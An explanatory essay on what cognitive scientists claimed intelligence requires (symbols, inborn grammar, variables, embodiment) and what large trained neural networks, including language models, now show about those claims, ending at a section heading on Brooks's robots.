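# What cognitive science said intelligence requires, and what large-scale AI training has shown

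## What it means to say that intelligence requires a mechanism

Cognitive science is the study of how minds take in, store and use information. Since the field began in the 1950s, many of its researchers, and many in artificial intelligence (AI), have held that intelligent behaviour depends on particular mechanisms. A mechanism is a specific way of representing or processing information that produces a behaviour in a mind or machine. Proposed mechanisms include rules that operate on symbols, a grammar that children have from birth, and an internal model of the physical world. On this view, a generally intelligent machine would need something of the kind built into it. Engineers have since trained neural networks on very large amounts of text and other data, with few of these mechanisms designed in. The networks now do much of what the theorists thought impossible without them, though this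 alone does not show that the theorists were wrong.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was the first person to earn a living from machine translation, but by 1960 he had lost faith in its main goal. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he imagined a story in which little John looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." The pen is a playpen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work this out, because readers rely on knowing the relative sizes of toy boxes, playpens and writing pens, which the story does not mention. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had set off much of the research, had supposed that enough words on either side of an ambiguous word would settle its meaning. Bar-Hillel answered that this holds for intelligent readers, but that Weaver had no grounds for extending it to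 machines.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues suggested putting the facts about sizes into the machine. He thought this would take a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical", and he doubted that stored facts would be enough. Someone who knows that a room holds eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

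For sixty years Bar-Hillel looked more or less right. *The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested the neural translation systems of the day on ambiguous sentences that only common sense resolves, and they got at most 60.1% right. In February 2026 a blogger asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, what "pen" means in Bar-Hillel's sentence (*Language models imply world models*, The Universe of Discourse, 2026). Although no engineer had given Claude a table of box sizes, it answered that the pen was most likely a playpen or animal pen, since a box would not fit inside a writing pen.

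### Why a program counts as evidence about minds

Researchers have treated programs as evidence about minds since cognitive science and AI began. Abrahamsen and Bechtel, in *History and core themes*, describe a symposium at MIT on 11 September 1956, which the psychologist George Miller later called the birthday of cognitive science. Miller spoke about the limits of immediate memory. Noam Chomsky asked what sort of rule system could generate the sentences of a human language. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented the Logic Theorist, the first working AI program, which found proofs for theorems in propositional logic. Newell and Simon later asked people to think aloud while solving problems, and wrote some of the strategies they heard, such as reasoning backward from the goal, into new programs. Running these programs showed that procedures drawn from psychology could solve the problems.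 Neural networks are also part of this history. In 1943, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts had shown that networks of simplified neurons could compute any logical function.

A running program shows that its mechanism is sufficient for a behaviour, but it cannot show that the mechanism is necessary. Newell and Simon nevertheless came to claim, in their "physical symbol system hypothesis" of 1976, that symbol processing is both sufficient and necessary for general intelligence. The claims at issue here are also claims of necessity.

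Evidence about neural networks can still bear on human learning, and vice versa. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) concedes that today's networks are trained on far more data than any person encounters, learn by a procedure with no known biological counterpart, and fail in ways that people do not. He nevertheless takes them as a provisional model of human learning, because nobody has a well-developed theory of how people learn and the networks solve recognisably similar problems.

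### Training a neural network

A neural network is a large collection of simple units with connections between them. Each connection has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects another. A modern language model has billions of weights. Before training, the weights are more or less arbitrary and the network can do nothing useful.

1. A program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common scheme, in an example from Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness".
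2. The network takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next.
3. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that did come next and computes an error, the loss. The usual loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the right token. If *p* was 0.02 the loss is about 3.9; if *p* was 1 it is zero.
4. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how the loss *L* would change if each weight *w* moved slightly. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: *w* becomes *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*, where η is a small number that fixes the size of the step. This is gradient descent.
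5. The program repeats the cycle over trillions of tokens.

The text already contains the next token, so nobody has to mark the answers by hand. Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions with good replies, and use human ratings to make preferred answers more likely. In reinforcement learning on tasks, the model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a program scores the result, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

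In-context learning is a trained network's ability to pick up a task from instructions or examples in its input. For example, a network given three English words with their French translations can translate a fourth. Its weights don't change, so it loses what it picked up from the instructions or examples once they are no longer in its input.

The designers choose the architecture, the data and the objective, but they put in no grammar and no list of facts. The architecture is the pattern in which units connect. Language models use the transformer, whose "attention" layers let each token draw on the tokens before it. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "bat", whose internal representation may drop its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The objective is the quantity that training pushes up or down. Rothschild thinks popular accounts give hardware too much credit and the choice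 of objective too little. It took ingenuity to see that learning a language, producing an image and playing chess could all become problems of predicting something and correcting the error. The approach does not always work, and he notes that general-purpose networks do not recover Newton's laws from observations of moving bodies unless someone builds special scaffolding.

Such choices give a network its inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. Every learner needs one, because the same data can fit more than one rule. The numbers 2, 4, 8 fit the rule "double each time", which makes the next number 16, but they fit *n*² − *n* + 2 equally well, which makes it 14. Millière (2024) explains in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science In the Age of Deep Learning* that designers of vision networks often use convolutional filters, which detect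 a feature wherever it appears in the image, so the network need not learn about cats separately for each corner of the picture. An architecture like this can make a mechanism easy to learn without containing it, so "not built in" is partly a matter of degree.

### Two kinds of brute force

Both critics and admirers say that such systems succeed by brute force, meaning that they use more computation instead of built-in knowledge of the task. The phrase covers two different things, and both appear in Richard Sutton's 2019 essay. "The Bitter Lesson" argues that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge.

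Search means going through possibilities. If every position has thirty legal moves, a chess program that looks four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, has 30⁴, or 810,000, lines of play to consider. It repeats this work for each new position and retains nothing that would improve its later play. Learning does most of its computation in advance and keeps the results as changes to the network's weights. A program that only searches has just the mechanisms its programmers wrote, which can be read in the code, while a trained network may have acquired mechanisms that nobody wrote and nobody has yet found.

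Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, ask how "refined versions of brute force" can come so close to human understanding, and they describe a language model's translating as a search through an encoded space of meanings. This is a fair metaphor, but training produced that space; no designer gave it to the model with the meanings already laid out. They also suggest that training on vast amounts of text supplies a rough substitute for grasping a problem as a whole. If so, the part of the process most worth explaining happened during training, before any search began.

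### Marr's levels

The standard way to clarify what sort of thing a mechanism is comes from a 1982 book by the vision scientist David Marr. He held that we completely understand an information-processing device only after explaining it at three levels. The top level is what the device computes and why. The middle level is the procedure, which covers how the device represents its input and output and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The lowest level is the physical hardware.

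Marr's example was a supermarket cash register. It computes addition because of how shopping ought to work: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not affect the bill, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. These conditions make addition the right operation, whatever notation the machine uses. Many procedures can carry out addition, and one that suits one notation may be hopeless in another. The number 37 in Arabic numerals is 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. With Arabic numerals, the usual method works from the right and carries. To add 58 and 67, one adds 8 and 7, writes 5, carries 1, then adds 5, 6 and 1 to get 12, which gives 125. The same procedure may run on entirely different hardware, since a child can follow it with a pencil and a cash register can follow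 it with transistors.

A machine could add 58 + 67 without carrying by looking up the answer in a table that stores the sums of all ten thousand pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Its answers to two-digit sums would be indistinguishable from the child's. For 358 + 467, the child can use the same procedure as before, but the table has no entry. "Adding requires carrying" is a claim about the procedure, while correct answers are evidence only about the top level. Errors can also be evidence about the procedure because, as Marr remarked, different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways when pushed to their limits. He and his colleague Tomaso Poggio were persuaded mainly by experiments on human perception that their first theory of how the brain matches the images from two eyes was wrong.

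### When a counterexample counts

"Ability Y requires mechanism X" means that nothing can have Y without X. A single system that really has Y and lacks X altogether would refute the claim. The designers may have built X into a system, the system may have learned X in training, or X may be absent. People who cite a successful network as a counterexample have usually shown only that its designers did not build X in, so the network could still have learned it.

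| State of X in a system that has Y | "Y requires X" | "Y requires designers to build X in" |
|---|---|---|
| Built in | untouched | untouched |
| Learned | untouched | refuted |
| Absent | refuted | refuted |

Even if a system did Y without X, we still would not know how people do Y. For example, the child adds by carrying, even though the lookup table gives sums up to 99 + 99 without it.

An apparent refutation of the claim that an ability requires some mechanism may fail because the test did not measure that ability. Keller and Eisenmann review a series of experiments on theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe. GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, matched people on standard false-belief tasks, but the tasks were probably in its training data, and it may have remembered the wording. On forty newly written tasks, it did about as well as six-year-olds. The psychologist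 Tomer Ullman then altered the tasks slightly. In one classic task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and so believes it holds chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and the older GPT-3.5 often still attributed the false belief. Later researchers found that many such errors disappeared when the text stated that a person can see into a transparent bag. Ullman's version had partly tested whether the model knew this, so the errors did not prove, as they had seemed to, that it had never had theory of mind.

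Scoring can hide an ability too. *New Trends for Modern Machine Translation with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) used the test suite of He and colleagues and an automatic measure that compares each translation with a reference. The translation that the researchers thought was probably better scored 0.7748, lower than the other's 0.8039. Millière recommends the precautions that psychologists take with infants and animals, such as using new materials, several tasks for one ability, and pairs of items that differ in only one way.

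The claim that intelligence requires a mechanism X can also fail because training produced X. Variable binding, for example, means keeping a role separate from whatever fills it, so that "the one who chases" can be the dog in one sentence and the cat in the next. Symbol systems have this by design. Researchers who examined the inner workings of trained networks found that the networks can learn a version of it, which Millière calls "fuzzy" because role and filler are separate only to a degree. Defenders of symbols can reply that the network succeeds because it has become a symbol system of sorts. Millière answers that they must then define "symbol system". If any structured representation counts, their claim is safe but has very little content. If only strict separation of role and filler counts, these networks may well be counterexamples. This seems right, and the same argument applies to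 many other proposed mechanisms.

X may also sit outside the network. A chatbot that sends its sums to a calculator can add, but the carrying happens in the calculator, which an engineer designed to do it. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, is harder to classify. Keller and Eisenmann list it among the evidence that language models have learned to produce something like symbolic reasoning without designed-in symbols. Centrone and colleagues cite it as a system that combines learning with symbolic reasoning, and contrast it with language models on their own. AlphaProof writes its proofs in a formal language and a separate program checks every step, so it is a hybrid system, and its result shows what the network and the checker can do together.

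The toy box is a harder case than any of these. Claude's answer is evidence against Bar-Hillel's "no imaginable program" if it reflects more than memory of a famous example. The blogger at The Universe of Discourse recognized this problem and tried another ambiguity, "what suit was the king". Claude took the question to be about playing cards, though some of its follow-up remarks on grammar were poor. This was one informal conversation. Farrell (2024), however, reported in *You, human* that GPT-4 translated "pen" into Italian as *penna*, the writing tool, while Google Translate and DeepL chose *recinto*, an enclosure such as a sheep pen.

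It is less clear what the right answers show about Bar-Hillel's other claim, that the sentence requires knowledge of the world. The blogger argues that coherent speech plausibly requires a model of much of the world, that Claude speaks coherently, and that Claude therefore probably has such a model. On this view, training produced the mechanism. *Learning Probabilistic Models of Word Sense Disambiguation* (2007) had already proposed learning from large collections of text as the practical alternative to writing the knowledge in by hand. But the blogger's argument assumes that coherent speech requires knowledge of the world, so it cannot test that claim. Farrell starts from the opposite belief, that machines see only the surrounding words, and concludes that the translation engines chose the enclosure without any grasp of size.

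Better tests would give stronger evidence of whether a network has learned to represent size. Bar-Hillel supplied a good pair of sentences, "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen", which use the same words but require "pen" to mean a writing pen in the first and a playpen in the second. To tell whether the network has learned such a representation or lacks one, though, researchers would have to look for it inside the network, alter it, and check whether the network's interpretation of "pen" changed from playpen to fountain pen.

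## The view that thinking needs symbols and inborn structure

Bar-Hillel worried about what a machine would have to know. Other theorists asked what form a thinker's knowledge has to take, and how much of that form a thinker must have before it learns anything. Their arguments differ a good deal, and some are only about human beings, though people often treat them as the single claim that neural networks can't think.

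### The physical symbol system hypothesis

The boldest claim came from Newell and Simon, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976): "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." A symbol here is a physical pattern, such as a pattern of voltages, that can form part of a larger pattern, an expression. The system holds a changing collection of expressions, along with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. It also has to be capable of two things:

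- *Designation.* An expression designates an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object, or behave in ways that depend on it.
- *Interpretation.* Some expressions designate processes, and the system can carry out a process when it has the expression for it. A computer that holds the list (ADD 3 4) and then does the addition has interpreted the list.

Newell and Simon also required that any symbol can designate any expression, that the system can build or change any expression, that expressions last until something alters them, and that there is essentially no limit on their number. A thermostat doesn't meet these conditions. Its metal strip bends with the temperature, but the thermostat can't combine that state with others into anything larger. Newell and Simon intended the conditions to include general-purpose computers, and they do.

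The hypothesis goes further than the point that a computer can run any computation someone can specify. Newell and Simon meant that the intelligent machine is itself a symbol system. Their hypothesis is interesting only if the symbols are the ones the system uses to represent what it is thinking about. A successful language model therefore doesn't confirm the hypothesis in this sense just because it runs on a digital computer, which is a physical symbol system by their definition. The same chips would process numbers in the same way for a weather forecast.

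Their evidence that symbol processing was sufficient for intelligence was twenty years of programs that solved puzzles, scheduled work, interpreted visual scenes and played chess. The first chess programs could only make legal moves, but later ones played like human beginners, and within ten or fifteen years they competed with serious amateurs. Their evidence that symbol processing was necessary came from people, the only generally intelligent system anyone knew well. Symbol-processing models already dominated research on human problem solving and long-term memory. They also cited the lack of competing explanations, since neither behaviourism, which explained behaviour by learned responses to stimuli, nor Gestalt psychology, which stressed the organisation of wholes, had shown that its mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks.

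By "necessary", Newell and Simon meant that any system with general intelligence "will prove upon analysis" to be a physical symbol system. They compared their hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, which survived the discovery of diseases without germs because it covers only most diseases. Their own claim allows no exceptions, and evidence from one species plus the absence of a good rival in 1976 is thin support for it. They did call the hypothesis empirical and said it could be false. It requires every generally intelligent system, human or artificial, to contain symbols, but it doesn't require designers to put them there. A network that became a symbol system through training would therefore count in its favour.

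### The systematicity argument

In the 1980s, connectionists proposed a rival theory that explained the mind with networks of simple units and learned connection strengths. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn responded in 1988 with what is still the best-known argument for symbols.

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, defended what they called the Classical view. It holds that mental representations have parts, that the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and their arrangement, and that mental processes depend on that structure. They illustrated this with two simple machines that infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. The expression "A and B" contains "A", and the same operation works for any conjunction, however long its parts.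 The connectionist machine has a node for "A and B" that excites a node for "A". No part of the first node means A, and its label is only there for the human reader, so the network would run the same without the label.

From this contrast they built an argument about people, which comes to the following.

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and the same goes for countless other pairs of thoughts. Thought is *systematic*.
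2. This holds so widely that it can't be an accident, and a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. If the two thoughts have the same parts, put together by the same operations, then a mind equipped for one is equipped for the other.
4. If each thought is a node without parts, a mind could have either one without the other. Nothing in the theory links them.
5. Nobody has proposed another mechanism that would make all minds systematic.
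6. So human thoughts have parts, and at the level of thoughts the mind is not a connectionist network.

Fodor and Pylyshyn compared the view in premise 4 to learning a language from an enormous phrase book. A tourist can memorise the sentence for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and not know how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but a native speaker who can say one can say the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that vocabulary, however, is like the phrase book, since knowing "cat" doesn't help with "deciduous conifer". They expected most animals to be systematic too. If an animal can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, it should be able to learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger.

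An older argument for this view is that people seem able, in principle, to understand unboundedly many sentences, and only a system that builds expressions out of parts could do that with finite means. Connectionists denied that human abilities are unbounded in this sense, and pointed to sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which almost nobody can understand. The argument from systematicity reaches the same conclusion without assuming that human abilities are unbounded.

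#### Why a list is no explanation

One reply to premise 4 is that a network could have all the nodes it needs. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, show what is wrong with this reply using a language with only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table can hold all four, and is probably the most efficient way to store so small a language. But if every speaker anyone meets has all four sentences, a lookup table doesn't explain why nobody has just three.

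A table can include or omit each of the four sentences aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible tables, and only one is complete. If speakers instead have the rule "a sentence is a name, then R, then a name", they can differ only in which names they know. Someone who knows both names has all four sentences, someone who knows only *a* has aRa, someone who knows only *b* has bRb, and someone who knows neither has none. None of these four kinds of speaker has aRb without bRa. With ten names there would be a hundred sentences and 2¹⁰⁰ possible tables, about 10³⁰, but the rule would still allow only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of speaker. If every speaker turned out to be one of those 1,024 kinds, it would be an astonishing coincidence under the table theory.

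The rule doesn't quite guarantee systematicity. As Goodale and Mascarenhas concede, someone could write a symbol system in which *a* may come first but never last, so its speakers could form aRb but not bRa. But that restriction takes an extra clause in the rule, so symbol systems, unlike networks, are systematic by default. A connectionist could add systematicity by adopting a policy of never building an aRb node without a bRa node. Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated this and objected that "it's not enough just to stipulate systematicity", because one also has to explain what in nature enforces the policy.

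This is why Goodale and Mascarenhas insist that good behaviour alone can't meet the challenge. A network that handles all four sentences perfectly might still be a list. They are right, but connectionists may be able to meet the demand for an enforcing mechanism. If training on ordinary data reliably produced networks with no gaps, and someone could explain why, then training would be that mechanism. A later section discusses experiments on whether it is.

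#### What the argument leaves open

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks could explain how a brain implements a symbol system. They pointed out that an ordinary computer processes symbols even though its circuits are a network of threshold-like elements. They objected to treating the network as a complete account of thinking. They also called the Classical view neutral on whether knowledge is inborn or learned. So the systematicity argument supports the claim that human minds, and probably animal minds, contain symbol structures that explain their systematicity. It leaves open whether an engineer must build such structures in or a network could learn them.

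A critic can also attack premise 1. According to *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025), two common replies in the long debate that followed were that specialised networks can be more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed, and that people are less systematic than they claimed. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky developed the first reply most fully.

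### Smolensky's tensor products

Smolensky had doubted that a concept keeps exactly the same meaning in every context. The coffee in a can, for example, is rather different from the coffee on a tree. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered with this inference: turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" meant something a little different each time, it would be hard to see why the conclusion follows. Requiring only that each relation be transitive isn't enough. "Furrier than" is transitive too, but "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are furrier than Ferraris" don't show whether turtles are slower than Ferraris.

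Smolensky accepted that thoughts have some sort of structure and looked for a way to give it to a network. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), he described a general method for binding a value, or filler, to a variable, or role, such as John to the role of the one who loves. Each role and each filler is a vector, which is a list of numbers. The network binds a filler to a role by multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives their tensor product. It represents a whole sentence by adding up the bindings.

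A very small example, leaving out the verb, represents John as (1, 0) and the girl as (0, 1). It represents the role of lover as (1, 1) and the role of loved one as (1, −1), and four units carry the results.

| | John loves the girl | The girl loves John |
|---|---|---|
| Lover binding | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Loved-one binding | 0, 0, 1, −1 | 1, −1, 0, 0 |
| Sum, the activity of the four units | 1, 1, 1, −1 | 1, −1, 1, 1 |

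The four activities for the first sentence form two pairs, (1, 1) and (1, −1), from which we can work out who does the loving. Multiplying each pair by the lover role (1, 1) and adding within the pair gives 2 and 0. Halving these gives (1, 0), which is John. The same steps applied to the second sentence give (0, 1), the girl. All four units are active in both sentences, and no single unit stands for John. Yet any network that can bind these two fillers to these two roles can represent both sentences, so it lacks the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn described.

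Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that John isn't a real part of this pattern. When a Classical machine writes "John loves the girl", the symbol "John" is on the tape and can cause things to happen, whereas the row of four activities contains only the sum. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, takes Smolensky's side and argues that a network can have systematic representations without implementing a Classical architecture. The two sides disagree about whether a part that the network can always recover is a real part. The same question arises about the "fuzzy" variable binding that Millière describes.

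On another point, the two sides were closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. Goodale and Mascarenhas report that Smolensky fully accepted that systematicity follows almost automatically from symbols, but takes considerable ingenuity to get out of a network. In his scheme, the designer supplied that ingenuity by building tensor products into the network. This showed that a network *can* have this kind of structure, but left open whether an ordinary network would learn it.

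### The poverty of the stimulus

Fodor and Pylyshyn took no position on what is inborn, but Noam Chomsky held that some knowledge of language is. His argument from the poverty of the stimulus is that children come to know more about their language than they could learn from what they hear alone. The usual example is how English speakers turn a statement into a yes-no question.

A child who hears many pairs like "The dog is hungry" and "Is the dog hungry?" could settle on either of two rules for turning statements into questions.

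- *Rule A:* find the first "is" in the sentence and move it to the front.
- *Rule B:* find the "is" that belongs to the main clause and move that one to the front.

Both rules give the right question for "The dog is hungry", but they give different results for "The dog that is barking is hungry". Rule A moves the first "is" and gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" To follow Rule B, the child has to treat "the dog that is barking" as a single phrase and move the "is" that comes after it, which gives the correct "Is the dog that is barking hungry?"

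Rule A looks simpler, since one can apply it from left to right without knowing how the words group together. But Chomsky claimed that children never try it, and that a person could go through much or all of life without hearing a sentence that fits one rule but not the other. If so, children can't have learned to prefer Rule B from the sentences they hear, and they must be born with a constraint that rules of grammar apply to phrases and clauses rather than to the order of words.

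When the data fit two rules, the learner's choice certainly depends on its inductive bias. The rest of the argument depends on testable claims. The sentences that distinguish the two rules may be less rare than Chomsky thought, or other sentences may show indirectly that phrases behave as units. The bias also might not be specific to language. A learner that already groups objects and events into wholes and parts might favour Rule B for that reason alone, in which case the argument would show that children start with some bias, but not that they start with a grammar.

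Chomsky's position was more extreme than "language is partly inborn". In a comment under *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* (2026), a post on the blog Language Log, the linguist Mark Liberman sums it up as the view that no fundamental aspect of language comes from experience, whether the individual's own or the species's, passed on through genes. Chomsky has suggested, among other things, that language comes from a mysterious mutation, or from physical laws that apply to any brain of a certain complexity. The post is about Yann LeCun, later a leading researcher on neural networks, who as a student in the 1980s read a book of the debate between Chomsky and the psychologist Jean Piaget. Piaget thought that people start with some structure but learn most of language. LeCun decided that Chomsky could not be right because "we learn everything".

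Chomsky argues more plainly than anyone else here that a mechanism must be built in, but his argument is about children and depends on how little language they hear. Griffiths and colleagues give estimates of 10 million to 100 million words for a human learner, against trillions for a large language model. A model that masters the rule for yes-no questions after reading trillions of words hasn't met Chomsky's conditions, so its success can't refute his claim about children. His argument also gave no reason to think that such a model would fail. Whether a network can learn the rule from as little language as a child hears is a separate question, on which there is now evidence.

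### The past tense

A sharp early dispute over a particular network was about English verbs. *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, published by David Rumelhart and James McClelland in 1986, described a network that took in the sound of a verb's stem and produced the sound of its past tense. Rumelhart and McClelland gave it neither the rule "add *-ed*" nor a list of exceptions. It adjusted its connections until "walk" gave "walked" and "come" gave "came". Along the way it made a mistake that children also make. After getting "came" right, it produced forms like "comed" for a while, then recovered. Psychologists had taken this mistake as a sign that a child has just discovered a rule, but the network made it without having any explicit rule.

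Steven Pinker and Alan Prince criticized the model thoroughly in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988). Three of their objections are very different in kind.

Pinker and Prince argued that the model made mistakes like "comed" because of the order in which it was given verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland started it with ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then suddenly added about four hundred more, most of them regular. For a while after that, the model put regular endings on irregular verbs. Pinker and Prince found no such jump in regular verbs in what children hear at the age when they begin to make the same mistake.

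Another objection, which is close to a proof, is that the model could not learn different past tenses for verbs that sound the same. It computed a function from sounds to sounds, so it could give only one output for each input. "Ring" and "wring" sound the same, but their past tenses are "rang" and "wrung", so no amount of training could get both right. In baseball, speakers say that a batter who hits a catchable fly ball "flied out", not "flew out", because they treat this verb as one made from the noun "fly". Sound alone doesn't carry that information. The objection is decisive against this model, but it shows that the model's input left out necessary information. It would not apply to a network that also received the verb's meaning, or its history as a noun, even if that network never acquired a rule.

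The objection most relevant to rules concerns unfamiliar verbs. English speakers can add *-ed* to almost any verb, including one they have just heard for the first time. The model produced odd past tenses for some verbs outside its training set, such as "membled" for "mail". Pinker and Prince took this to show that it had learned which sounds tend to go together, but not the general concept of a stem to which an ending is added. Fodor and Pylyshyn, who reviewed the dispute in the same year, described the model as a device for computing correlations between the endings of verbs and the forms of their past tenses. They thought Pinker and Prince had the better argument "by quite a lot".

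Pinker and Prince claimed that rules are indispensable in explaining how people know and learn language. Their claim requires the rules to be present in human speakers, but "add *-ed*" itself can't be inborn, since most languages don't have it. At most, the capacity to form such rules is inborn. The paper also dealt with only one small network and offered no proof about larger ones.

### Pinker's list and Marcus's variables

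Pinker returned to the subject in *The Blank Slate* (2002), where he listed five things that "generic" connectionist networks handle badly. The first is telling a kind from an individual, because a network that represents a thing as a set of features has no way to tell two identical chairs from one. The second is compositionality, since "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" use the same words but mean different things. The third is quantification, the logic of words like "some" and "every". The fourth is recursion, which lets one thought contain another, as in "Mary suspects that John knows". The last is categorical reasoning, by which people conclude that a man is a grandfather because his child has a child, even if he doesn't seem like a typical grandfather.

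Pinker knew that the brain is a network, but he denied that a "generic" one, a "uniform tangle of neurons" with no special wiring, could have combinatorial thoughts of the human kind. He thought that people have more elaborate structure and that much of it is inborn. The implications for language models are less clear. Griffiths and colleagues note that attention in a transformer can be viewed as a version of the memory addressing central to symbolic computing, since information at one position can direct the network to another. A defender of Pinker could therefore say that a transformer isn't generic. But a transformer contains no logic and no grammar, and Pinker never defined "generic" precisely enough to settle whether it qualifies.

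The psychologist Gary Marcus gave the most exact account of why a network might fail. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he considered one of the simplest rules, identity, in which the output is the same as the input. Suppose a network with four input units and four output units is trained on even numbers in binary, such as 0010 → 0010, 1000 → 1000 and 0110 → 0110. When it is then given 1111, an odd number, it outputs 1110, whereas people who have seen the same examples mostly answer 1111.

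The reason is the learning procedure, gradient descent, which changes each weight by −η ∂*L*/∂*w*. For a weight that leads out of an input unit, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the activity *x* of that unit multiplied by an error term δ from the unit at the other end, so the change is −ηδ*x*. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the last input unit has *x* = 0 throughout training and its outgoing weights never change. Meanwhile, the last output unit learns to output 0 every time. Learning the other three digits doesn't help, because each output unit learns its own weights. Marcus called this training independence. A person seems to represent the rule with a variable, "for any *x*, the output is *x*", and that rule applies regardless of which values the variable has had before.

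Marcus and colleagues had reported in 1999 that infants do something similar. Seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to strings of syllables with a pattern such as "ga ti ga". They then heard strings of new syllables, and paid more attention to those that broke the pattern, such as "wo fe fe", than to those that kept it, such as "wo fe wo". Because the syllables were new, the infants can't have relied on which particular sounds had occurred together. The result doesn't show whether they were born with variables or acquired them in seven months, though Marcus favoured an inborn basis.

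Of these arguments, Marcus's comes closest to a claim about what designers must do. It shows mathematically that training this kind of network on these inputs and examples won't produce the rule, so someone would have to supply it, for instance by making every digit share the same weights. Marcus accepted such networks as ways of implementing operations on variables, much as Fodor and Pylyshyn would have. But the derivation requires an input unit that was never active in training. For a network whose units have all been active in a great many different examples, the argument is a conjecture.

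In a 2022 online essay against the idea that larger models would be enough, Marcus wrote that the failures Fodor and Pinker had pointed out in 1988 had not gone away. His examples included an image generator, DALL-E 2, that had trouble with "a red cube on top of a blue cube". To build a machine with general intelligence, he argued, "we are going to need to learn something from humans", including how they reason and how they represent language. This turns an explanation of how people think into advice on building machines. The advice needs separate support, because a machine might reach the same abilities another way. Marcus partly concedes this. He says the Wright brothers didn't mimic birds but did learn something from how birds control their flight, and that knowing what to borrow is probably most of the challenge.

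## The view that intelligence must start from a body and a model of the world

Marcus would borrow variables and rules from the human mind. Other critics of scaling would start with more basic abilities that adults share with infants and animals, such as moving through a room or expecting a dropped cup to fall. These critics disagree about whether such abilities require an inner model of the world, and those who think they do also disagree about how much of the model is inborn.

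### Dreyfus on skill and relevance

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI of Newell and Simon's generation in *Alchemy and AI* (1965) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He accepted that people sometimes solve problems by working through explicit steps, but argued that they far more often respond without considering alternatives, as when they recognise a face or brake for a cyclist. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart called this "knowing how", as opposed to "knowing that". A learner driver may follow an instructor's rule to change gear at a set speed, but an experienced driver responds to the whole situation instead.

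Dreyfus did not think programmers could solve this by writing more rules. A rule applies only to some situations, and someone has to recognise which features of a situation matter. A person betting on a horse normally looks at its age and past results, but the jockey's hay fever could matter if the track is full of pollen. Programmers could add a rule for when to consider hay fever, but they would then need another rule for when that one applies. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because their bodies, needs and culture give them a sense of what is relevant, which they never had to put into words.

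This was an argument against symbolic AI. The regress doesn't arise for a trained network, since nobody gives it rules of relevance. Dreyfus saw this, and in a 1988 essay he and his brother welcomed the return of neural networks. But they doubted that a network would have the inductive bias to generalise as people do unless it shared human needs and had something like a human body.

Language models are evidence against this view, at least for language. They have no bodies, yet they usually pick out what matters in a request. They may have learned to do this from text written by people, who have bodies, and from human ratings of their answers. If so, Dreyfus was right that a sense of relevance comes from having a body, but wrong that each learner needs one.

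On physical skill, Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares a journalist's 50 hours of supervised driving, enough to pass the test in Florida, with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's self-driving system has covered, plus billions in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, the journalist would have driven 1,500 miles. The comparison leaves out everything the journalist had learned about moving around before the first lesson. Still, Waymo's cars show that a machine can learn to drive without a human body, though it had sensors and wheels to learn with. A later section covers Richard Sutton's more recent case for learning from experience.

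### Brooks's robots without maps

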